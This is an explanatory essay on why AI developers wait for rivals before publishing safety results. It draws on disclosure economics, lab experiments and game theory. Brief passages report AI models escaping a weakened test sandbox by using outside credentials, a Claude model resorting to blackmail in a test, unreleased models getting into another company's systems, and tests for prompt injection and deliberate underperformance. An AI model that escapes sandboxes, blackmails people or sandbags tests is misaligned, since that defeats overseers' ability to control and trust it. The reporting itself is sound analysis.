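# Why AI developers wait for others to publish safety results first

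## What developers publish about safety and what makes a number look bad

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and many publish part of what they find. Most of this is voluntary, although California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A safety result is a finding about how a model, or the safeguards around it, behaves in tests or in use. It is usually a rate, a score or a count, such as a model helping with 2% of dangerous requests.

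Readers can judge a developer on a safety result only if the developer publishes it. A rival with a similar or worse system can avoid that judgment by staying silent. Each developer may therefore prefer that another go first, and if they all wait, the public learns less than it would if they all published. The first-publisher disadvantage is the extra harm to a developer's reputation, sales or legal position from publishing a result before its rivals publish theirs. A bad number is a published result that readers take as unfavourable to its publisher. It often comes from a hard test rather than a bad system.

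### System cards and their readers

Most safety results reach the public in a system card, which some developers call a "model card". In it, a developer reports its tests and safeguards for a model, usually at release. These documents have grown long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, counts 14 pages in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, and 217 in the accompanying safety report.

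Hardly anyone reads all 217 pages, and those who read parts of the card look for different things. Business customers want to know whether the product will embarrass them or leak their data. Journalists look for a finding that would make a story. Regulators compare the card with the developer's promises and legal duties, investors look for problems that could lead to lawsuits, and rivals look for hints about capability and numbers they can beat. Outside graders read it too. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, a panel grades nine developers from A to F. Many of these readers see a figure second-hand, without the page that explains the test.

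### The main kinds of result

Misuse tests measure whether a model can or will help someone do harm, for example by answering questions about chemical weapons. Behaviour tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one such behaviour test, in which Anthropic ran its Claude models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, and a model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model. The 39% rate sounds alarming to readers who don't know how the test was set up.

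An attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of tested scenarios, in which an attacker gets what they want, so lower is better. Google reported a rate of 0% for Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of hidden instructions, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. As the report notes, this does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

Developers also publish counts from real use, which can be hard to classify as good or bad. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or a laxer filter. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

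Incident reports describe something that went wrong outside a planned test. For example, OpenAI has published its view that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which unreleased OpenAI models got into another company's systems.

### One system, five figures

A hypothetical developer tests one model with 200 requests for help breaking into computers. Without any safeguards, the model gives working instructions for 160 of them, or 80%. With refusal training and a filter, it does so for 4, or 2%.

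The failure rate rises if the tester tries each request ten times and counts the request as a failure if any try gets through. If each try independently has a 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A stricter grader might also count partial help, such as naming the right tool without explaining its use. If that raises the single-try rate to 6%, the chance over ten tries is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%.

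| Safeguards | Tries per request | What counts as failure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | Working instructions | 2% |
| On | 1 | Any useful help | 6% |
| On | 10 | Working instructions | 18% |
| On | 10 | Any useful help | 46% |
| Off | 1 | Working instructions | 80% |

(Real tries are not independent. Some requests never get through and others nearly always do, which pulls the ten-try figures down, while an attacker who learns from each refusal pushes them up.)

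All five figures are accurate. But a developer that publishes 46% beside a rival's 2% looks 23 times worse even though their systems are identical, because its test was more thorough. Real tests also differ in how many tries they allow. In the hacking tests that the Future of Life Institute tabulated, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if its model succeeded within 12 tries, while Meta reported results for anything from one try to 30.

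### Before and after mitigation

The most debated choice is whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report both results. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. If a developer has trained refusal in along with everything else, no such version exists, and the developer has to build a "helpful-only" model for the test.

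Results from a model without safeguards approximate the worst case, since attackers can remove safeguards by jailbreaking the model (talking it out of its restrictions), retraining it or stealing it. Results with safeguards on show how well the safeguards hold against the attacks the testers thought of. These results give only a lower bound on the harm, because someone may later think of a better attack.

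Either figure alone can mislead. A model with dangerous knowledge that refuses reliably may be fit for sale through a monitored service, but the developer should not let people download it. A model that knows little and complies readily is fairly harmless today, but its safeguards need work before the next, more capable model. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues tried measuring both figures on four models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on a set of chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of realistic dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as often as o1 but scored only 45% on the chemistry questions, so either figure alone would have hidden a difference between models. The exercise was a demonstration rather than a safety assessment, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards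 and used the chemistry questions as a stand-in for a test of dangerous knowledge.

The case for reporting risk both with and without mitigations seems sound, but doing so requires developers to publish the figure most likely to hurt them. Meta judged that, without mitigations, its Muse Spark model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers, and that with them the remaining risk was "moderate or lower". A journalist could truthfully use either finding as a headline, but the first is more striking.

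In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI reported results both with and without safeguards for o1, Anthropic reported only results from a "low-refusal" model, and Google reported only results with safeguards on. Meta wrote one sentence about weapons risks for Llama 3.1. Developers have since moved closer to what Bowen and colleagues favored. By mid-2026, Anthropic and Meta were both testing helpful-only versions of their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish results for models without guardrails, and in October 2026 Google published such results for Gemini 4 Carbon's hacking tests.

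### Late cards, missing cards and what developers publish now

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading companies pledged to publish safety reports for all major releases more powerful than the current best. They made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) noted on 9 April that the report had still not appeared, a week after a company spokesperson called it "forthcoming". Google said it had tested the model before release, but it published the results weeks after launch. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* records the defence that the White House pledge never required companies to publish the report at the same time as the model.

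OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (excerpted in AllSides, 2025).

Neither episode is good evidence that developers hide bad numbers. The reports give no sign that either company was withholding any, and haste explains a late card at least as well. The episodes do suggest that the companies faced few consequences for staying silent. Critics complained of broken promises, and Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer, found the missing card "a little concerning" but did not want to overreact. A month later, OpenAI opened a web page of safety scores and promised to update it between launches, NBC Los Angeles reported.

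Broader surveys of the industry look worse. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives AI companies an average score of 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, which may explain some of the drop.

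By June 2026 the large differences lay between companies. The Future of Life Institute checked what each had published about dangerous capabilities and tendencies in its flagship model:

| Developer (model) | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automating AI research | Deception or scheming | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
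| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta (Muse Spark) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (Grok 4.1) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (GLM 5) | No details | One capability score | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek (V4), Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 Max), Mistral (Large 3) | No | No | No | No | No |

The leading developers have published more since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two levels of safeguards, and the company publishes a separate, redacted *Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI disclosed an unfavorable finding, that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on misuse risks, outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperforms on tests.

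However, even a very long document can be selective. Mowshowitz complains that Google compared Argon sometimes with one older model and sometimes with another, so that Argon always came out better. That would be selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes favourable results and withholds, delays or blurs the rest.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that developers wait for one another rests on four premises:

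1. Readers blame the publisher. They think less of the company that published a bad number, whether or not its rivals would do worse.
2. Readers do not mark silence down enough. If they assumed the worst of every silent company, silence would stop paying and nearly everyone would disclose, a chain of inference called unravelling.
3. The benefits of publication are shared. Rivals, researchers and the public all learn from a result that one company paid to produce.
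4. The cost falls once others have published, because readers then have something to compare the number with.

The first two give a silent company an advantage over a candid one. The third means that a developer's own gain from publishing may not make up for that disadvantage. The fourth gives a reluctant developer a reason to wait, because without it the developer would have no reason to expect a better time to publish later.

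None of the four is obviously true in every case. On blame, *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) built a story about a "controversial" model around OpenAI's own admission that Astra had become harder to monitor. But one critical article doesn't show that OpenAI lost customers, and the record is mixed even for Anthropic's widely reported finding that a Claude model would resort to blackmail in a test.

Professional graders do mark companies down for not publishing safety information. The Future of Life Institute panel gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment, though the institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work because companies control what they disclose. Ordinary readers probably penalize companies less for what they leave out, since they don't keep track of it.

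Publishing safety results helps people outside the company, since officials can prepare for a dangerous capability only if someone tells them about it, and outside experts can catch errors in a test only if they can see it. Developers can also benefit themselves. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies that disclose earn more trust than those that say nothing, and that some will want a reputation as the best in their class. If that gain is big enough, a developer should hurry to publish first.

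The sandbox test is a fair illustration of why publishing a safety result harms a developer less once others have published theirs. Help Net Security compared Mythos 5's 39% only with the rates for other Claude models. Without a rival model's result on the same test, a reader cannot tell whether 39% was unusually bad or typical of the industry.

### Other reasons for silence

Developers also withhold safety results for reasons unrelated to waiting for others to publish, and people often confuse these reasons with waiting. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a developer would publish if every rival already had, since a developer that was waiting would then publish too.

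A company that keeps a safety technique secret for competitive advantage would keep it secret even after others published, because rivals could still copy it. A safety result gives rivals less to copy, since it is mostly a number. Charnock and colleagues separate the worry about rivals from the worry about scrutiny when they discuss models that developers use in-house. Describing how the company uses these models might expose a proprietary way of working, while admitting that they run with little human oversight might attract scrutiny, which is also the worry with a bad number.

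A company that cut its safety tests to launch sooner has no results to publish, whatever its rivals do. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute gave Nolan and Kahn this kind of explanation for the lapses of 2025, pointing to the growing pressure to be first. More safety staff or a slower schedule might fix that problem, but neither would do much to get a company to publish finished tests when it dislikes the results.

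Some details would also help attackers, and a responsible developer should withhold them even if it is the last to publish. The Seoul commitments make an exception for disclosures that would increase risk, but this applies much more clearly to a working method of attack than to the rate at which attacks succeed. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. A developer that cites security while withholding even the summary may have a good reason, or it may only want to avoid publishing a bad number.

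## Why silence should reveal bad results, and why it often does not

Waiting for rivals to publish first makes sense only if readers don't penalize silence enough. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently argued that buyers should assume roughly the worst of a silent firm. This is the best argument against the idea that silence benefits a firm, and it is precise enough that we can see where it fails.

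### The unravelling argument

Suppose that many firms sell products that look alike but fail at different rates. Each firm can publish its failure rate or stay silent. Buyers can't tell the silent firms apart, so they pay each of them what an average silent firm's product is worth. The firm with the lowest failure rate could charge more if buyers knew its rate, so it publishes. The average product among the silent firms is now slightly worse, and buyers who realise this pay those firms less. The best of the remaining silent firms then has the same reason to publish, and this repeats until only the worst firm is silent. It gains nothing by publishing, because buyers have already inferred that it has the highest failure rate.

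The argument rests on three main assumptions:

- The firm knows its result, and buyers know that it does.
- The firm can prove the result at no cost. It may stay silent, but it can't lie or be vague.
- Buyers draw the correct inference from silence.

It also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good, and that publishing affects the firm only by changing what buyers think of its product.

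Suppose failure rates x are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a product is worth 1 − x to a buyer. If every firm is silent, the average product is worth 0.5, so every firm with a failure rate below 50% does better by publishing. The remaining silent firms have failure rates from 50% to 100%, and their average product is worth 0.25. Every firm below 75% then publishes, followed by every firm below 87.5%. Each round halves the silent group until almost no firms are left.

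If silence revealed bad results in real markets, laws forcing firms to disclose would be redundant. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) gives evidence against this. American car dealers, restaurants and hospitals all opposed disclosure rules, which they would have had little reason to do if their silence had already revealed the same information. And when Los Angeles County made restaurants display their hygiene grades, restaurant sales became more sensitive to hygiene, so diners must have learned something new.

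### When publishing has a cost

Now suppose that publishing costs a firm an amount c, measured in the same units as the product's value. For an AI developer, c could include legal risk, staff time and the damage from a bad headline.

Let x* be the failure rate at which a firm is indifferent between publishing and silence. Firms below x* publish and firms above it don't. The silent firms are spread evenly between x* and 1, so their average failure rate is (1 + x*)/2 and buyers pay them (1 − x*)/2. A firm at x* that publishes gets 1 − x*, less the cost. Being indifferent means that

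1 − x* − c = (1 − x*)/2

which gives x* = 1 − 2c.

If publishing costs a firm c = 0.2, it publishes only when its failure rate is below 60%. The 40% of firms with the highest failure rates stay silent, and buyers pay 0.2 for their products. If c = 0.5, no firm publishes.

The share of firms that stay silent grows twice as fast as the cost of disclosure. When a firm near the disclosure threshold stops publishing, it raises the average quality of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to the next firm.

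Buyers know that silence is bad news, and on average they pay silent firms the right price. But they can't tell a firm that fails 61% of the time from one that fails every time, and the better firm won't pay 0.2 to prove it is better.

### When some readers think nothing of silence

Set the cost back to zero, and suppose instead that a share n of readers are naive. They assume that a silent firm is an average firm, with a product worth 0.5. The other readers reason correctly, and the firm's reward is the average of what all its readers think the product is worth. The indifferent firm now satisfies

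1 − x* = n × ½ + (1 − n) × (1 − x*)/2

Doubling both sides and collecting terms gives (1 + n)(1 − x*) = n, so x* = 1/(1 + n).

If half of readers are naive, the worst third of firms stay silent, and this time readers do overvalue their products. Those products are worth 0.17 on average, but the market values them at 0.33.

Naivety alone can't silence a whole industry, though. Even if every reader is naive, firms that are better than average still publish, because they don't want readers to take them for average. It takes a cost to silence the good firms too. With both a cost and naive readers, the same steps give x* = (1 − 2c)/(1 + n), so each problem makes the other worse:

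| Cost of publishing, c | Naive readers, n | Firms publish if their failure rate is below | Silent firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | None |
| 0.2 | 0 | 60% | Worst 40% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 67% | Worst third |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | Worst half |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% | Worst 60% |

Which problem dominates matters for policy. Teaching readers to be suspicious helps if n is large, but it does nothing about c. (In these formulas all firms decide at once, so they leave open whether c falls after rivals publish, which the next section takes up.)

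### When the firm may have nothing to publish

Silence also doesn't reveal a bad result if readers can't be sure that a result exists. Ronald Dye modelled this in 1985. Some firms never measured their failure rate and can't prove that they didn't, so readers can't distinguish them from a firm that is withholding a bad result.

In the running example, suppose that a share q of firms have no result, publishing is free, and every reader reasons correctly. Tested firms then publish only if their failure rate is below x* = 1/(1 + √q), which is 67% when a quarter of firms are untested. As a check, the silent group is then half untested firms, worth 0.5 on average, and half tested firms with bad results, worth about 0.17 on average. The average for the whole group is 0.33, the same value a firm with a 67% failure rate would get by publishing.

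The threshold is the same when a quarter of firms are untested as when half of readers are naive. Dye's explanation seems to fit AI closely, because outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran. Under his explanation, a developer also has a reason not to run a test, which a later section covers.

### When a good result doesn't pay

Hotz and Xiao found a reason for firms to hide good results even when publishing is free. In their model, two firms sell products that differ in quality and in some matter of taste. Some buyers want as much quality as they can get, while others only want enough. If one firm reveals that its product is good, buyers may see the two products as closer substitutes. They then shop on price, the firms undercut each other, and both can make lower profits.

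Something similar could happen if a bank stayed with one AI supplier because it wasn't sure that the cheaper one was safe. If a published comparison showed that both passed, the suppliers would be left competing only on price. But this explains why a developer might hide a good result, and the developers here are worried about bad ones.

In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng drop the assumption that everyone agrees on what is good. They point out that a firm may not know which audience it faces, and that it may dislike risk. Suppose an AI model refuses 90% of borderline requests. A regulator might value that at 0.9 and a paying customer at 0.1, with the values reversed for a model that refuses 10%. If developers at both extremes stay silent, neither audience can tell which kind of model it is looking at, and both settle on about 0.5. A developer that dislikes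 risk prefers that to a gamble between 0.9 and 0.1. A developer whose model refuses 50% of requests gets 0.5 from both audiences anyway, so it can publish safely.

Both conditions are necessary. If firms didn't mind risk, one could still rank them by how much they expect to gain from disclosure, and unravelling would start again from the top. Bond and Zeng's evidence comes from business schools, where the top-ranked are the least likely to publicise their rankings and the middle-ranked the most likely. For AI, the idea applies best to results such as refusal rates and hacking skill, which some customers want and some officials fear. It applies less to results such as the rate at which a model leaks private data, which nobody wants to be high.

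Publishing a good result can also set an awkward precedent. If the next year's result is worse and the firm would rather not publish it, the firm may have to explain why. This should worry companies that release several models a year a lot.

### Why some firms publish bad news anyway

With a single fixed cost, no firm above the threshold ever publishes. But real companies, including AI developers, do publish bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) accounts for this by giving each firm its own cost, which outsiders can't see. A firm publishes if the value of its product, minus this cost, is at least what buyers would pay if it stayed silent. If every firm has the same cost, the model gives the formula x* = 1 − 2c in the running example. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for the rest, it becomes Dye's model.

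Suppose that half the firms can publish for free and the other half face a cost of 0.4, so the average cost is still 0.2. Buyers now pay about 0.28 for a silent product. Firms with no cost publish if their failure rate is below 72%, and the others publish only if theirs is below 32%. Firms with no cost and failure rates between 60% and 72% now publish, though they would stay silent if every firm's cost were 0.2. But the overall share of firms that stay silent rises from 40% to 48%.

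A firm publishes very bad results only if the cost of publishing is negative, meaning that publishing brings a benefit that doesn't depend on the results. If a firm's product fails 80% of the time, it is worth 0.2, but staying silent brings the firm 0.28. The firm would need a separate benefit of about 0.08 to make up the difference. Bertomeu and colleagues mention penalties for silence and gains from coordinating with competitors as possible sources of this benefit. For an AI developer, a reputation for candour could be another.

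They tested the model on 19,060 yearly observations of companies whose managers could choose whether to forecast earnings. Managers were more likely to issue a forecast when earnings turned out well, but they also issued many pessimistic ones. The average cost of disclosure was 1.77 and its standard deviation was 4.04, both measured in standard deviations of earnings. If costs follow a bell curve, as the estimate assumes, they were negative about a third of the time. The estimate also assumes that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. If the two are related, the costs can't be determined from the data. This is a serious limitation when applying the numbers to AI, because a worse safety result surely brings worse publicity.

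The model also implies that firms may publish even when publishing is costly. If the worst products are far worse than the average one, buyers may value a silent firm's product so little that every firm prefers to pay the cost and publish. The worst outcomes people worry about from AI are catastrophic, but they may not push developers to publish in this way, because buyers price in only the harm they expect to suffer themselves. A company that buys a chatbot for its help desk suffers almost none of the harm if a stranger uses the same AI model to make a pathogen. So that risk may hardly affect what customers will pay, and they may not care much whether the developer published a biology test.

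### What people do in the laboratory

Researchers can measure how many readers are naive. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) built a game with none of the other obstacles. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could report it or say nothing. Reporting was free and lying was impossible. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high guesses, whatever the true number was. The 212 participants, all students at New York University, each played 45 rounds with changing anonymous partners and took both roles.

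If the theory held, senders would report everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers would treat every skip as a 1. But senders reported the number 5.7% of the time when it was 1, 40.8% when it was 2, 88.6% when it was 3, and almost always when it was 4 or 5. The unreported numbers averaged 1.584, while receivers guessed 2.022 on average, so they knew that silence was bad news but underestimated how bad. About 18% of their guesses after a skip were 3, the average of all five numbers, as if skipping were unrelated to the number.

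Senders mostly responded sensibly to this. Silence brought an average guess of 2.022, so a sender with a 2 had nothing to gain from reporting, and unravelling stopped there. The average guesses match what we would see if about 31% of receivers naively guessed 3 every time and the rest guessed the true average. Under the formula above, that share of naive receivers would lead roughly the worst quarter of firms to stay silent. This estimate is rough because the real guesses were scattered, but it suggests that naivety causes moderate rather than total silence.

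A repeat with 120 people at Harvard, many of them not students, gave much the same results. People may not have improved partly because the mistake cost them little. After a skip, a receiver who guessed 2 instead of the best answer, 1.5, lost less than 3% of the round's expected earnings.

Jin and colleagues also tested ways to fix the problem. In the main game, receivers never found out the true number. When the researchers revealed it after every round, play moved towards full unravelling. Telling receivers the average of the reported numbers had no effect. But telling them how often senders had reported and skipped each number improved their guesses, and senders then reported more. People seem to need to see that senders tend to skip the low numbers.

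Brendel's *Limits of Unraveling* reviews the wider evidence from experiments and real markets. It similarly concludes that buyers fail to treat silence as a sign of poor quality, especially in complicated markets, and that sellers mostly exploit this rationally.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulated AI market with 330 participants. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were built to be right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

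Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was a partial disclosure because a third of the bad systems also scored well. A final group, with nine bad systems out of ten, saw both an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which together identified the good system with certainty. The experimenters decided what to disclose, so the study tested how people interpret disclosures, not whether firms choose to make them.

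The accuracy score didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. On each set of ten decisions, it added about 1.2 correct answers when three systems were bad and 0.8 when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was small and could have been chance. The gain shrank mostly because seven of the eight systems with high scores were good when three systems were bad, but only one of the four with high scores was good when nine were bad. A high score is therefore much less useful to buyers when most products are poor, which is also when they need it most.

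People who saw no scores overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. They hardly improved, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. The pool of systems changed each round, so experience with one system was little help in judging the next. AI customers are in a somewhat similar position when developers replace their models every few months. Even with full disclosure, participants who could identify the good system with certainty used AI for only 58% of decisions, so some of the reluctance to rely on AI evidently has nothing to do with missing information.

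### Has AI safety reporting unravelled?

The largest count of missing results covers China. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported that 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. Only nine had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models.

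Taken at face value, this percentage shows almost no unravelling, but the way SemiAnalysis counted makes it look worse. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its flagship and released it in eight sizes would get credit for one release in eight. The total also includes 116 research models, which may never have had many users. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and count their versions differently. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so this count can't show how much worse China is.

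SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities that covered hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on how one counts versions.

SemiAnalysis also stressed that the lack of a published result doesn't show that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek, for example, describes running safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but a general description isn't a result for a particular model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated research institute, which in July 2025 released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. CAICT's tests have found high risks, but most of the reported results are anonymised, so readers know that some models did badly but can't tell which. This is very close to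 Dye's model, in which a bad result can stay hidden because nobody knows whose it is or whether it exists.

The government may also make publishing harder. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the Chinese developer Z.ai ran a public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai later took the list down, and its website now says that future findings will go through state databases. These were flaws in other people's software, so the case isn't quite the same as a developer withholding a bad safety result for its own model. But it shows that a company willing to publish may not be entirely free to do so.

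Some AI companies outside China also appear to have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe, though the grades cover much more than disclosure.

Meta's recent history looks the most like unravelling. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute put Meta in a second tier, well behind the top three, whose companies had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk. By June 2026 Meta had published results in four of the five danger areas that the institute checked, and it had risen from sixth place to fourth. The theory predicts such disclosure from a company just below the leaders. But over the same period xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the companies further down still published almost nothing, so any unravelling has been only partial.

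The pattern of disclosure among AI developers may not be unravelling, in which firms with better results disclose first. The developers that disclose most are also among the richest and most closely watched, and they have more staff to run tests and more to gain from the trust of governments and large customers. Their results might be no better than those of the silent companies. They also publish some unflattering numbers, which fits the model with random disclosure costs better than the one with a simple threshold.

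Published AI safety results also don't meet the assumption that firms can prove their results. The hypothetical developer in the previous section could truthfully report a failure rate of 2% or 46% for the same system, depending on the test. If companies can choose the test, even the one with the least safe system may be able to publish a reassuring result, so readers learn less from both published results and silence.

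Still, the silence of so many companies suggests they had little incentive to publish. If customers had punished silence heavily, the safest of the nine Chinese developers could have won business by publishing detailed results and letting buyers suspect the other eight. None seems to have found this worth doing on any scale. The reader naivety measured in the laboratory is too small to explain this by itself, and better-than-average firms should publish even when every reader is naive. More likely, many models went untested, publishing had drawbacks, or customers didn't care enough about the results to pay for them. The count can't distinguish between these explanations.

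Indexes and counts that name the silent companies should help a little, but they leave out the information that helped receivers in the laboratory, which was how often senders withheld each number, including the bad ones. SemiAnalysis could list which models had no results, but not how those models would have scored. Somebody else has to test them to find that out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did so for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It noted that the developer had reported no results on agent security, then measured how often attackers could hijack the model using the most effective of 31 public attacks. With enough such tests, readers could learn whether silent companies have worse results.

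## Why publishing first can cost more than publishing second

Publishing a bad number may become cheaper once a rival has published one, a possibility that the formulas in the last section left out.

### A figure with nothing beside it

Suppose a developer reports that its AI agent leaks private data in 20% of tests, and no other developer has published a result for that test. Readers will compare the 20% with whatever figure they have, which may be the result for the company's older model or zero. Even if most rival agents leak data 30% of the time, the developer will probably get bad headlines for a relatively good result.

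The next developer to publish has an easier time. If its own rate is 18%, it can announce that it beat a rival's 20%, although 18% would have looked almost as bad if published first. If its rate is 22%, journalists have more reason to treat the problem as industry-wide instead of blaming one careless company.

Developers that publish later can see the first developer's result before deciding whether to publish their own. Suppose the first developer reports a leak rate of 20%, and its four rivals have rates of 10%, 18%, 30% and 40%. If only the rivals with lower rates publish, the published figures are 10%, 18% and 20%. The first developer then has the worst published result, even though it ranks third among the five developers.

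Publishing first also has advantages. The first developer to publish chooses the test and explains it in its own words, and later developers may have to use the same test or say why they didn't. The first developer also gets credit for candour that later ones can't claim. Waiting makes sense only if these advantages are smaller than the extra harm of publishing first.

### A game between two developers

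The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Developers A and B each have a bad safety result and decide at the same time whether to publish it. Each publication benefits both developers by b, perhaps because both learn from the test or because officials come to trust the industry more. A developer that publishes alone also loses C. If both publish, each loses a smaller amount, c. (In the last section, c was the only loss from publishing, but here it is the loss to each developer when both publish.) The difference between C and c is the first-publisher disadvantage.

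Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 2b − c, 2b − c | b − C, b |
| A stays silent | b, b − C | 0, 0 |

If its rival publishes, a developer gets 2b − c by publishing and b by staying silent, so it publishes when b is greater than c. If its rival stays silent, it gets b − C by publishing and 0 by staying silent, so it publishes when b is greater than C. When b is greater than both c and C, both developers publish without waiting for each other.

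Now let b fall between the two costs, so that c < b < C. With b = 3, c = 2 and C = 5:

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game, in which each developer does best by copying the other, whether that means publishing or staying silent. If developer A thinks that developer B will publish with probability p, publishing is worth 4p − 2(1 − p) to A and silence is worth 3p, so A publishes only if p is above two-thirds. A believable promise or a shared release date could raise p above that threshold, and nobody would have to enforce it, because neither developer gains by breaking it.

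If publishing together costs more than b but less than 2b, the problem is harder. With b = 3, c = 4 and C = 6:

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 2 each they get from publishing to the nothing they get from silence. A promise to publish wouldn't help because each developer would gain by breaking it, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 3 for silence would make both publish. A fine of 2 would create an assurance game, in which each developer would publish only if it was confident enough that the other would too.

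Sometimes only the first publication brings a benefit. If one developer reports an attack that works on every model, a second report of the same attack adds little. Both developers then get b once, however many of them publish. With b = 3, c = 1 and C = 2:

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each of the two developers would rather publish the safety result itself than have nobody publish it, but would much prefer that the other did. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Without a way to decide who publishes, in the symmetric equilibrium each developer publishes half the time, so a quarter of the time neither does. Confidence in the other developer makes this failure more likely, because a developer that is sure its rival will publish stays silent. The developers need a way to choose who publishes, such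 as taking turns, or they could pay an outsider to run the test.

None of these payoffs include the benefit to the public, which may be far larger than the benefit to either developer. If c were greater than 2b, both developers would be better off not publishing, though the public might still want them to.

### Waiting for the other to lead

The tables assume the developers decide at the same time, but real developers can watch each other. In the assurance game, once A has published, B gets 4 by following and 3 by staying silent, so B follows. Suppose A has by then taken the full loss of 5 from publishing alone, and B's publication doesn't reverse any of it. A still gets a benefit of 3 from each publication, so it ends up with 6 − 5 = 1, which is better than 0. A developer that is certain its rival will follow should therefore publish first.

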